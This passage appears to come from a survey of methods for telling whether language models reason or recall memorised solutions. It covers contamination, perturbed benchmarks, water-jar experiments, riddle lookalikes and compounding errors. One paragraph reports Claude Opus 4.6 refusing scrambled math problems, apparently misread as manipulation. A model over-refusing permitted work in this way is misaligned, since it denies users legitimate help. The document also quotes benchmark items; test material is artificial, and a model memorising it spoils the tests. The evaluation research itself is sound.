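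Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these searches miss. They examined Olmo 3, a model whose training data is published, and counted a training item as a "semantic duplicate" of a test problem if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the problem. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. The most effective standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

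Training data can also contain exact copies of test problems. About half of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error its developers have since corrected. Outsiders could find this only because the data were public.

Most models' training data are secret, so the assessor has to rely on dates. A model can't have trained on a problem that nobody had published when its training ended. New competition problems are therefore useful, but only until later models can train on them, and a new problem may still closely resemble an old one.

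An assessor can also look for signs of contamination in a model's output. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, deleted the final question from GSM8K problems. Thirteen models still gave the original answer 20 to 37% of the time, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. But the missing question is often easy to guess. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she uses seven and sells the rest for $2 each. Someone asked to respond to this story for the first time, without the question, would probably still work out that Janet earns $18. The test would be more convincing if it used problems that could end with any of several questions.

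### A newly written twin of an old test

Another way to detect contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote others that took a given number of steps to solve. After checking the answers and matching their magnitudes to those in GSM8K, the researchers kept 1,205 of the 2,108 problems and called the set GSM1k.

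The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k.
- Two older models, trained on text from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets.

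Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Most of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, whatever their size. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had memorised part of it. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that careful data filtering explains why the leading models did well. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose accuracy didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. They think that strong models had learned enough elementary reasoning to solve new problems even if they had also seen the old ones. The weaker models had also done more than memorise answers. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

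### Why a clean problem can still be familiar

GSM1k was new to every model, but its writers had imitated GSM8K. A model could therefore have been trained on thousands of problems of the same types without having seen any of GSM1k's 1,205 problems. Training a model on one half of a test and then testing it on the other half can show how much this kind of practice helps.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on solutions to half of the problems in a test, or to reworked duplicates of that half. The table shows the model's accuracy on the unseen half and on a related test. MuSR consists of reasoning problems about short stories, and its related test is a set of detective puzzles. MBPP and its related test, HumanEval, are both sets of Python tasks.

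| Training material | MuSR, unseen half | Detective puzzles | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 28.3% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3% | 27.7% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworked duplicates of the other half | 86.2% | 29.3% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that were not duplicates | 68.6% | 25.1% | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, Olmo 3's accuracy rose by about 20 points on problems it had never seen in any wording, so it had learned something that all the problems in the test share. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization" because the gain did not extend to the detective puzzles. That is weak evidence of shallowness, though, since the model scored close to chance on those puzzles and might have failed them whatever it had learned. On MBPP, the gain did extend to the related test, and on ZebraLogic, the reworked duplicates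 did not help at all.

The researchers also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. Of the 0.1% of training items most similar to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 items (0.4 × 0.001). When they mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at this rate for each problem, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data. But the researchers duplicated 125 problems at once, so one training example in 20 was a MuSR duplicate. Duplicates of any one test may make up a smaller share of real training data.

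An assessor who finds no copies of a test problem has ruled out only the simplest kind of familiarity. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second test from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If a model improves on the first test but not on the second, it has probably learned the first test's problem types.

### Generating variants from a question template

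Surface changes can reveal recall even when the training data are secret. Researchers usually make the changes with a question template, a problem in which they have replaced the names and numbers with variables. (A solution template, by contrast, is something the solver has stored.) The typing problem could become:

*X can type a manuscript in a hours and Y can type it in b hours. How many minutes do they need if they work together?*

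The answer is 60ab/(a + b). The researcher then lists the names that X and Y can take and sets conditions on a and b, such as requiring a whole-number answer. This condition allows the original values of 10 and 5, which give 200 minutes, and 9 and 6, which give 216. It rules out Bob and Jim's 12 and 10, which give 327.27. A computer can then produce as many versions as the researcher wants.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They used a program to check that each template reproduced the original answer, and they reviewed ten versions of each manually. They also re-examined any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

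Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers in a question lowered scores more than changing the names, which made little difference. For GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, the overall drop was negligible. Scores also varied from one set of 100 versions to another, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B, though some of this variation is due to chance.

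Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that contamination may have raised the original scores. A model that has memorised an answer would lose its advantage when the numbers change. But new numbers can also cause calculation errors, so the researchers kept them close to the original range. People can also do slightly worse after a surface change. In Reed and Bolstad's study, 18% of the students who had the typing solution in front of them failed to write a correct equation for the problem about Bob and Jim.

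### Adding an irrelevant clause

The best-known result in *GSM-Symbolic* comes from a different surface change, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and even GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Showing the models several solved versions of the same question did not fix this. The researchers concluded that models try to reproduce the solution steps in their training data instead of reasoning formally.

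This conclusion depends on the clauses being irrelevant. In the typing problem, a clause about a letter Florence typed yesterday would have no bearing on the manuscript. But if the clause were that Florence usually stops for an hour at lunch, a careful solver might reasonably add the break, and marking that answer wrong would penalise a sensible reading of the question.

A re-run in March 2026 examined this weakness. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses based on the three published examples. After malformed questions were removed, 945 remained. GPT-5.5 then classified each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and labelled only 117 of the 945 (12%) truly irrelevant.

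One of the 117 clauses offered a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, but the customer was buying fewer. In one ambiguous clause, from a basketball problem, reviewers later reclassified three of Qasim's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which would plausibly change the total.

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the questions. On the full set, accuracy dropped by almost the same amount as in the original study. On the 117 audited questions, the drop was 0 to 2 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The re-run used the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so better models can't explain the smaller drop. GPT-4o handled irrelevant clauses well once the ambiguous ones were removed.

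The re-run has several limitations:

- The original questions remain unpublished, so they may have been less ambiguous than the new ones. The similar drop on the full set suggests that the two sets were alike but doesn't prove it.
- The two models that audited the clauses often disagreed. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 36% of them and GPT-5.5 only 12%, although the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection.
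- A clause that one model confidently calls irrelevant may also be one that other models find easy to ignore. The audit could therefore have removed some fair but difficult questions along with the ambiguous ones.
- With 117 questions and an accuracy of about 95%, chance alone can move a score by about four points in either direction. The result rules out a collapse like GPT-4o's 32 points but not a small effect.

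Even so, the re-run removes most of the support for the claim that an irrelevant clause makes these models fail. The 65% drop should no longer count as evidence about current models, and it is doubtful evidence about 2024 models until someone can inspect the original questions.

### Sentences borrowed from other problems

Sun and colleagues' November 2025 study may have the same fault. They inserted sentences into GSM8K problems. Some were general statements without numbers, and the others came from different GSM8K problems and usually contained numbers. In the hardest condition, they inserted twice as many sentences as the original problem contained.

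| Model | Original | One general statement | One borrowed sentence | Hardest condition, borrowed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.4% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 96.1% | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 94.1% | 94.0% | 84.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5% | 55.4% | 47.5% | 12.0% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that models are extremely sensitive to irrelevant numbers, but they chose the borrowed sentences at random, and some changed the meaning of the problem. In one problem, Toula buys pastries for $694 and the question is "How much was the total cost?" The researchers added that a tree will cost $90 to plant, and the model answered $784. In another, Rosie runs at 10 miles per hour for three hours, and "after that, she runs 5 miles per hour". The researchers inserted a sentence about Jennie just before "after that", so "she" could mean Jennie. Gemini 2.5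 Flash calculated how far Jennie would run in seven hours and got no credit.

These are two of nine wrong answers that the researchers print in full. In five others, the model didn't use the added sentence. For instance, o3 miscounted the years between ages 23 and 34, a mistake it might also have made on the original problem. The clearest case of real distraction came from a small DeepSeek model, which multiplied the fibre needed for a robe by the number of lessons a teacher gives. In the last case, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a relevant delay for a distraction and discarded it. Nine examples are too few to show how common each kind of error was, but they show that several kinds contributed to the drop.

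Ambiguity probably can't explain the largest drops. In the hardest condition, Gemma 2 2B fell to 12%, but o3 still answered 94% of the problems as intended, so most of them must have remained understandable. The strongest models dropped only three or four points, and ambiguous problems could account for much of that. Before using such a test, an assessor should have people solve the altered problems, then remove any on which their answers differ.

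### Scrambled text

Some surface changes can't introduce ambiguity because the solver can reverse them exactly. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 such changes to competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. Examples include reversing the order of the words, writing the text back and forth across a grid, and alternating the words of two problems. In nearly every case, the prompt explains how to recover the original text.

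GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Models with downloadable weights did much worse, losing up to 54% on average, and some solved no problems under certain alterations. When the text ran back and forth in rows, Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems and Qwen3 30B scored 16%. When the same text ran up and down in columns, Gemini fell to 65% and Qwen3 to about 1%.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. The score therefore reflects how often the model attempted the problems, so an assessor should report refusals separately from wrong answers.

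The losses of the open models are also hard to interpret. To succeed, a model has to decode the text and then solve the problem within 32,000 tokens. Models read text in chunks of several letters, so an alteration that breaks up words can make decoding very difficult. A model that runs out of tokens while decoding gets no credit, even if it could easily have solved the decoded problem. The results show that the open models depend heavily on normal formatting, but they don't show that the models recalled the solutions. GPT-5.4's results are easier to interpret, because a model that succeeds must have both decoded the text and solved the problem.

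GPT-5.4 did less well with ordinary typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard slips lowered its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, from 95% to 79%. With extended reasoning switched on, it lost an average of 14.7 points across the tasks. The contrast may be partly because typing errors can destroy information, whereas Golikov and colleagues' alterations preserved all of it and came with instructions. Each score is based on only 100 questions.

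More selective changes can have larger effects. For the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), experts edited olympiad problems in ways that kept the answer the same but exploited mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. On one problem, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 70% to 20%. This problem was presented as an example of a large drop, so it doesn't show how often such drops happen. It does show that a model can pass many random variants and still be vulnerable to one that an expert designs.

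### Disguised languages

In a linguistics olympiad, contestants receive sentences in a language they don't know, along with translations, and have to work out the rules. A model that already knows the language can skip this reasoning. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *LINGOLY-TOO* by respelling the languages in 82 problems from the UK competition.

The respelling has to preserve the patterns that a solver needs. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after e or i, and *-suz* after o or u. The respelling can swap the pair e and i with the pair o and u, because the ending still matches the vowel before it. Splitting up the pairs would make the pattern much harder to find. Experts therefore wrote separate rules for each problem, and two olympiad medallists confirmed that a sample of the respelled problems required the same reasoning steps as the originals.

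The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, while the highest score on the disguised ones was 48%, by GPT-5. Scores tended to drop more for widely spoken languages, at least among the harder problems, as one would expect if models had been using their knowledge of the language. GPT-4o translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh even after the researchers removed the information needed to work out the answer. Scores fell by a similar amount on five problems from 2025 that were not yet online, so models must have benefited from knowing the languages and not only from having seen the problems.

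Unfamiliar spelling could also make a problem harder for someone who doesn't know the language. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues randomly gave 172 people either the original or the disguised version of one of six easier problems. People scored 5.7% lower on the disguised versions. On the same problems, the models' average drop was 8.6%, but for reasoning models it was 5.8%, almost the same as for people. Without the human trial, an assessor might have attributed the whole drop to the models' reliance on memory. The trial used only six easy problems, so it doesn't show how people would do on the harder ones, where the models scored lowest.

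### Invented facts

*MemoReason* applies the same approach to factual documents. Researchers wrote 12 questions about each of 100 texts, most of them introductions to Wikipedia articles, and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each new text consistent. If an article reported 14 casualties (nine injured and five dead), the invented numbers also had to add up.

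The 15.7% drop reported earlier was the largest for any model on any kind of question. It came from a small model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, on questions that required non-numerical inference. Across all questions, the nine models lost between 1.3 and 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which means its error rate nearly doubled, from 4.3% to 7.7%. When the researchers had another model spend more effort on reasoning, the gap remained.

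The models seldom relied on the real facts, which matched only 1 to 3% of their wrong answers to reasoning questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also could not have reached 92.3% by remembering the answers, because they were about people and events that don't exist.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and answers, and human reviewers had to correct almost half of them. A later audit still found 15 questions with subtle faults. These errors, together with the 12% of clauses that passed GPT-5.5's audit, suggest that assessors should not rely on model-written test items that no person has checked.

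### What a pass rules out

A model that solves the typing problem for 9 and 6 hours has not simply recalled the answer to the version with 10 and 5, because that answer is 200 minutes and the correct one is now 216. If a model succeeds on many versions with new names, numbers and wording, it is very unlikely to be recalling individual answers. The strongest models in these studies have largely passed such tests, with small drops in accuracy that have several possible causes.

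But a solver using the multiply-and-divide shortcut would also pass, because the shortcut gives the right answer for every pair of numbers the question template can produce. The researcher's formula for marking the answers is the same shortcut, multiplied by 60 to convert hours to minutes. To detect the shortcut, the assessor has to change a condition it depends on, for example by having the two typists work for different lengths of time.

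## Testing with problems on which the familiar solution fails

A structural change, such as Florence's extra hour, is a better test than a surface change because a solver who follows the template will get a wrong answer that the assessor can predict, in this case 3 hours 20 minutes.

Suppose a solver with only the template answers 3 hours 20 minutes 90% of the time, and a solver with the general procedure does so 2% of the time. That answer is then 45 times as probable from the solver with only the template (0.90/0.02). A right answer to Bob and Jim's problem is about equally probable from either solver.

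The calculation assumes that few other mistakes lead to the same answer. A student who overlooked the words about the extra hour would also answer 3 hours 20 minutes, so the assessor needs several changed problems, preferably with different predicted errors.

### Luchins's water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic experiments of this kind in 1942. Participants had to measure out a given amount of water using three unmarked jars of known size. The problems below come from *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012), which adapted the task for a study of meditation.

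| Kind of problem | Jars A, B, C | Goal | Practised formula, B − A − 2C | Short solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 6 = 100 | None |
| Either method works | 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 39 − 15 − 6 = 18 | 15 + 3 = 18 |
| The formula fails | 14, 39, 8 | 6 | 39 − 14 − 16 = 9 | 14 − 8 = 6 |

*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) describes Luchins's procedure. Luchins gave people six practice problems, then two problems that either method solved, one on which the formula failed, and two more that either method solved. In one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two problems after practice used the long formula. Luchins called this persistence in an old method *Einstellung*, German for "attitude" or "setting".

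Shulman objected that the long formula takes only a few seconds, so looking for a shortcut might take more time than it saves. People who stay with a method that works may still be able to see the alternative. The problem on which the formula fails is better evidence of whether they can. In one of Luchins's experiments, 58% of schoolchildren failed it under normal conditions, and 97% failed it when the experimenters timed them and said that the result would affect their grades.

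Luchins claimed that the amount of practice made no difference after the first problem. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Practice problems | Used the short solution on both of the first either-method problems | Solved the problem on which the formula fails |
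|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The students with 40 practice problems got 98% of them right. They solved the last one in 18 seconds on average, compared with 32 seconds for students who had only one practice problem. Judged by accuracy and speed, they had become better at water-jar problems, yet more than half of them failed a subtraction that nearly everyone without practice could do.

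The groups were small, and the 43% was six students out of 14. Students who had just solved 40 problems may also have been tired or bored. Crooks and McNeil marked answers to this problem only as right or wrong, so their results don't show how many students who failed had used the old formula. Other evidence suggests that the practised solution does get in the way. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper on attention deficit disorder, describes studies in which people thought aloud or had their eye movements recorded. Even while looking for another solution, they kept starting with parts of the old one.

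Few researchers have copied this design directly for language models. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) reported signs of a mental set in GPT-4o and two Llama models. The evidence was mainly that the models took more steps than people to solve simple problems, which could have many causes. *MemTrapBench* (2026) is closer to Luchins's design. It has a model use one complicated strategy for 30 to 40 turns of a conversation, then gives it a similar-looking problem with a much simpler solution. Most researchers instead assume that models already got the practice during training, and they change a problem that models are likely to know.

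### Competition problems that need a new method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, started with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each, changing as little of the text as possible. The original method still solves the simple version but not the hard one. Both versions have new answers, so a model can't succeed by recalling the original answer.

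| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the hard versions than on the simple ones, and Gemini scored 12.9 points lower. Both did about as well on the simple versions as on the originals, so new numbers and wording can't explain these drops.

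In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in a row, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard version, the three present in a particular order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must still be in a row, but with the second presenter in the middle. Any of the 10 people can be in the middle, and their two neighbours can present in either order, which gives 20 successful outcomes. There are 720 ways to choose three people in order, so the probability is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the three had to be in a row, but treated that as the only condition and answered 1/12.

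### How many errors came from the old method

Huang and colleagues ran the problem 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it right in half of the runs. Only 30% of its errors were like that answer, which on its own looks like clear evidence of a template. The model could evidently solve the problem and didn't always fall back on the old solution.

The researchers estimated the share of such errors across the hard set in two ways. They first counted wrong answers that matched the answer to the original problem, which made up 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors, 10 of Gemini's 61, and less than 10% of the errors for most other models. This count misses cases in which a model applies the old method to new numbers and gets a new wrong answer, so they also checked 20 errors by hand. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to methods or assumptions carried over from the original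 problems.

If the 40% held for all of o1-mini's errors, the old method would account for errors on about 24 of the 279 hard problems, or 9%. The old method therefore caused some of the failures, but not the full drop. The estimate also depends on the researchers' judgement of a small sample. An assessor can avoid much of this uncertainty by applying the template to each changed problem before the test and recording the answer.

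### Showing the model the original solution

Huang and colleagues also put each original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the simple versions from 58% to 83%, as expected, since the same steps still work. On the hard versions, its score rose from 39% to 49%, while o1-mini's stayed at 78.5%.

The score did not change because, with the example, o1-mini solved 24 hard problems that it had failed before and failed 24 that it had solved. Huang and colleagues conclude that the example supplied useful knowledge for some problems and misled the model on others. But a model's answers vary from one run to the next, as they did on the round-table problem, so some of these 48 would probably have changed without an example. To measure the misleading effect, the researchers would also have to count how many answers change when the model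 tries the problems again without the example.

In another comparison, the researchers replaced the original problem with a random one from the same branch of mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored 41% on the hard versions and o1-mini scored 76%, both lower than with the original. On balance, the original solution was more useful than a random one, even though its method no longer worked.

### When the changed problem is easy

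The main objection to this test is that a solver with a general procedure for the original problem might fail the hard version because it is harder, even without relying on a template. Huang and colleagues asked for versions that required deeper understanding and more advanced skills. Some have polynomials of higher degree, and others have numbers so large that listing every case is impractical.

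In the water jar experiment, 95% of the students who had no practice solved the problem on which the formula fails, so difficulty can't explain why so few solved it after 40 practice problems. Researchers can't remove a familiar problem from a model's training to make the same comparison, but they can change the problem in ways that keep it easy.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, did this with RoR-Bench, which has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images, all in Chinese. Seventeen people collected puzzles and homework problems, mostly at elementary-school level, and changed a few words in each so that it needed a completely different solution. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km per hour. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours 18 minutes. In the changed version, they drive away from each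 other and never meet.

Every model scored much lower on the changed text problems, by 52 percentage points on average. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86% to 30% and DeepSeek-R1 from 86% to 23%. Long reasoning before the answer made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% with it and 27% without it.

The image problems were mostly based on well-known optical illusions. GPT-4.5 and o1 were among the best models on the originals, but on the altered versions GPT-4.5 fell from 91% to 18% and o1 from 90% to 19%. They often began by naming the familiar illusion. Recognising the problem type helped them when the illusion was present but misled them when it wasn't.

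### Whether a sensible reader would correct the problem

The changed problems had to stay as close as possible to the originals, so a reader might take a change for a misprint. A teacher given the problem about cars driving apart could reasonably assume that the student had miscopied it, and explain the usual solution. The English translation is also ambiguous, because it says the cars travel "in the opposite directions", which is true of cars approaching each other too. The main scores come from the Chinese version, which is clear. But as with the ambiguous clauses in the follow-up to *GSM-Symbolic*, an assessor has to check that a changed question has only one sensible reading.

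Yan and colleagues tested the misprint explanation by telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and should be read literally. They also tried giving the models examples, either the original problem with its solution or five other changed problems with their solutions.

| Problem and prompt | o1 | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no help | 86.1% | 80.9% | 86.5% |
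| Changed, no help | 29.9% | 26.6% | 22.7% |
| Changed, with the guarantee | 41.0% | 37.2% | 26.3% |
| Changed, with the original as an example | 38.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| Changed, with the guarantee and the original | 49.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |
| Changed, with five other changed problems | 43.9% | 38.5% | 27.8% |

The guarantee and the original together recovered only about a third of o1's loss, and DeepSeek-R1 hardly improved. Some of o1's errors without this help may have been answers to the question the user seemed to mean, though the guarantee could also have worked by making the model read more carefully. The guarantee also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models given it often became too literal, for example by questioning what "fair" meant in a problem about a fair game.

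Thirty-two of the changed text problems have no solution, such as finding a ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. GPT-4.5 identified these as unsolvable only 13% of the time. With the guarantee and one example of another unsolvable problem, it did so 58% of the time, so inability does not explain many of its earlier failures. It had apparently answered as if every problem had a solution, as nearly all textbook problems do. The same help raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate only from 3% to 11%.

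Yan and colleagues acknowledge that brain-teasers often trick people too. Without human scores on the same problems, we can't tell from their results how much of the drop is specific to models.

### Removing the right option

In a multiple-choice test, an assessor can remove the familiar answer without changing the question. Suppose the options for the original typing problem are 3 hours 20 minutes, 5 hours, 7 hours 30 minutes and 15 hours. The assessor replaces the first with "None of the other answers", which is now correct. A solver who works out 3 hours 20 minutes will see that it is missing and choose the new option. A solver who has only learned to pick the most familiar-looking option will probably choose wrongly.

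*None of the Others* (2025) proposed this method and predicted that some models would do worse than chance. Real tests often include a "none of the others" option, but it is seldom correct, so a model that relies on this pattern will avoid it.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, applied the method to 16 models. Accuracy dropped by 10% to 93%, and several large, widely used models fell below chance. Models trained specifically for reasoning had much smaller drops, but a model's size was a poor predictor of its drop. Accuracy also fell more on questions from a public test than on private ones, which suggests that contamination had contributed to the original scores. Results were similar whether the questions were in English or in professional Spanish translation.

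Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drops as weakness in reasoning by elimination. But a solver that recalls the right answer can notice that it is missing without eliminating anything, so success on this test doesn't rule out memory. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a model may solve the problem and still avoid an unusual option. To tell whether a model can't solve the problem or is avoiding the option, an assessor could first ask for the answer without any options. A model that correctly answers 3 hours 20 minutes and then chooses 5 hours from the list can solve the problem but has trouble with the format.

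### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet, changed a few words in each to remove the trick, and gave the same altered riddles to people and models. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual explanation is that Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and no trick is needed because Monday is the day after Sunday.

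Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. Their average accuracy over both kinds of question ranged from 58.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. 100 adults also each answered three riddles and three lookalikes, with no time limit. The table shows results for six of the models, the average for all nine, and the results for the adults.

| Solver | Riddles | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
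| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People averaged 66% across the two kinds of question and models averaged 68%, so a single score would have hidden that they failed on opposite halves of the test.

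People scored 80.5%, so the lookalikes were not too hard, and most readers took them literally instead of assuming a misprint. These findings also address both objections to the earlier tests. The question "How is this possible?" may hint at a trick, but people received the same hint as the models.

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to lookalikes, the models used wordplay, an unusual meaning or some other trick. This shows that they treated the questions as riddles, but not that they had recalled particular solutions, because the category includes more than repeated answers to the original riddles.

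Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models could recall the riddles, by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue the text exactly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. For each standard deviation closer a model's continuation was to the real text, its odds of solving the riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the lookalike were 24% lower. Using the memorized answer for both questions would produce these opposite effects, which differences in difficulty alone would not.

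However, a model that has memorized a riddle can still avoid the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the lookalikes, while Claude solved 35%. Gemini seems to have detected when the original answers no longer applied.

Some of the lookalikes have more than one defensible answer. A cowboy who leaves on Monday could still have a horse called Sunday. The researchers decided to accept such alternatives after seeing the responses, but their original, stricter marking gave the same overall pattern. Even under the more generous marking, only 25 December counted as correct for the end of Christmas, although some traditions continue the celebration into January. A few questions like this can't account for a difference of 34 points, but they make small differences between models unreliable.

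### A fairer comparison with people

A more serious limitation of the human comparison is that the models had probably met most of these riddles in training, whereas few of the people knew them. The researchers excluded eight responses because the participant already knew the item. The people were therefore like the water-jar students who had no practice, and the models were like those who had a lot. People who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also say that the horse was called Sunday. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people reason more flexibly than models, but to show this they would need to test people who know the original riddles as well as the models do.

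The results also apply only to quick answers, because all nine models ran without extended reasoning and the prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. RoR-Bench found little benefit from extended reasoning in early 2025, but models trained for reasoning did better in the study by Sánchez Salido and colleagues. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86% is therefore the best available sign of how far newer models may have overcome the problem, but one high score on 30 riddles is not enough to show that they have.

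An assessor can test a current model with a control that serves the same purpose as the students without practice. For each changed problem, the assessor also asks a question that needs the same reasoning but doesn't resemble the familiar problem. For the cars that drive apart, the question could be whether two people who walk away from each other along a straight road will ever meet. If the model answers no but calculates that the cars meet after 2 hours 18 minutes, it has the knowledge it needs but is following the familiar solution. If it gets both questions wrong, the familiar solution may not be the cause.

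## Testing with longer problems and recombined steps

An assessor can also keep every step familiar but change how many steps there are or how they fit together. In a length test, the solver needs more of the same steps. Someone who has learned the typing problem with two typists might get a version with five, which adds three terms to the equation. In a combination test, the solver has seen all the steps before, but never together. A student who has practised unequal hours in some problems and partly finished jobs in others might get a problem with both. A solver with a general procedure should pass either test, apart from slips, which become more likely as problems get longer.

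### How small errors add up

Suppose a solver gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error spoils the answer. For a problem with n steps,

P(correct answer) = pⁿ

which has the same form as Reed and Bolstad's formula for students' equations. A solver who gets 99% of steps right completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time.

The effect is large in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum.

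| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Both columns describe a solver that knows the procedure and follows it at every size. A curve that falls, even to zero, therefore doesn't show that the solver has no procedure.

The formula also assumes that the solver never recovers from an error. If a solver goes wrong with probability ε at each step while its work is correct, and recovers with probability c at each step after an error, its accuracy levels off at c/(c + ε). With ε = 1% and c = 4%, accuracy never falls below 80%, however long the problem.

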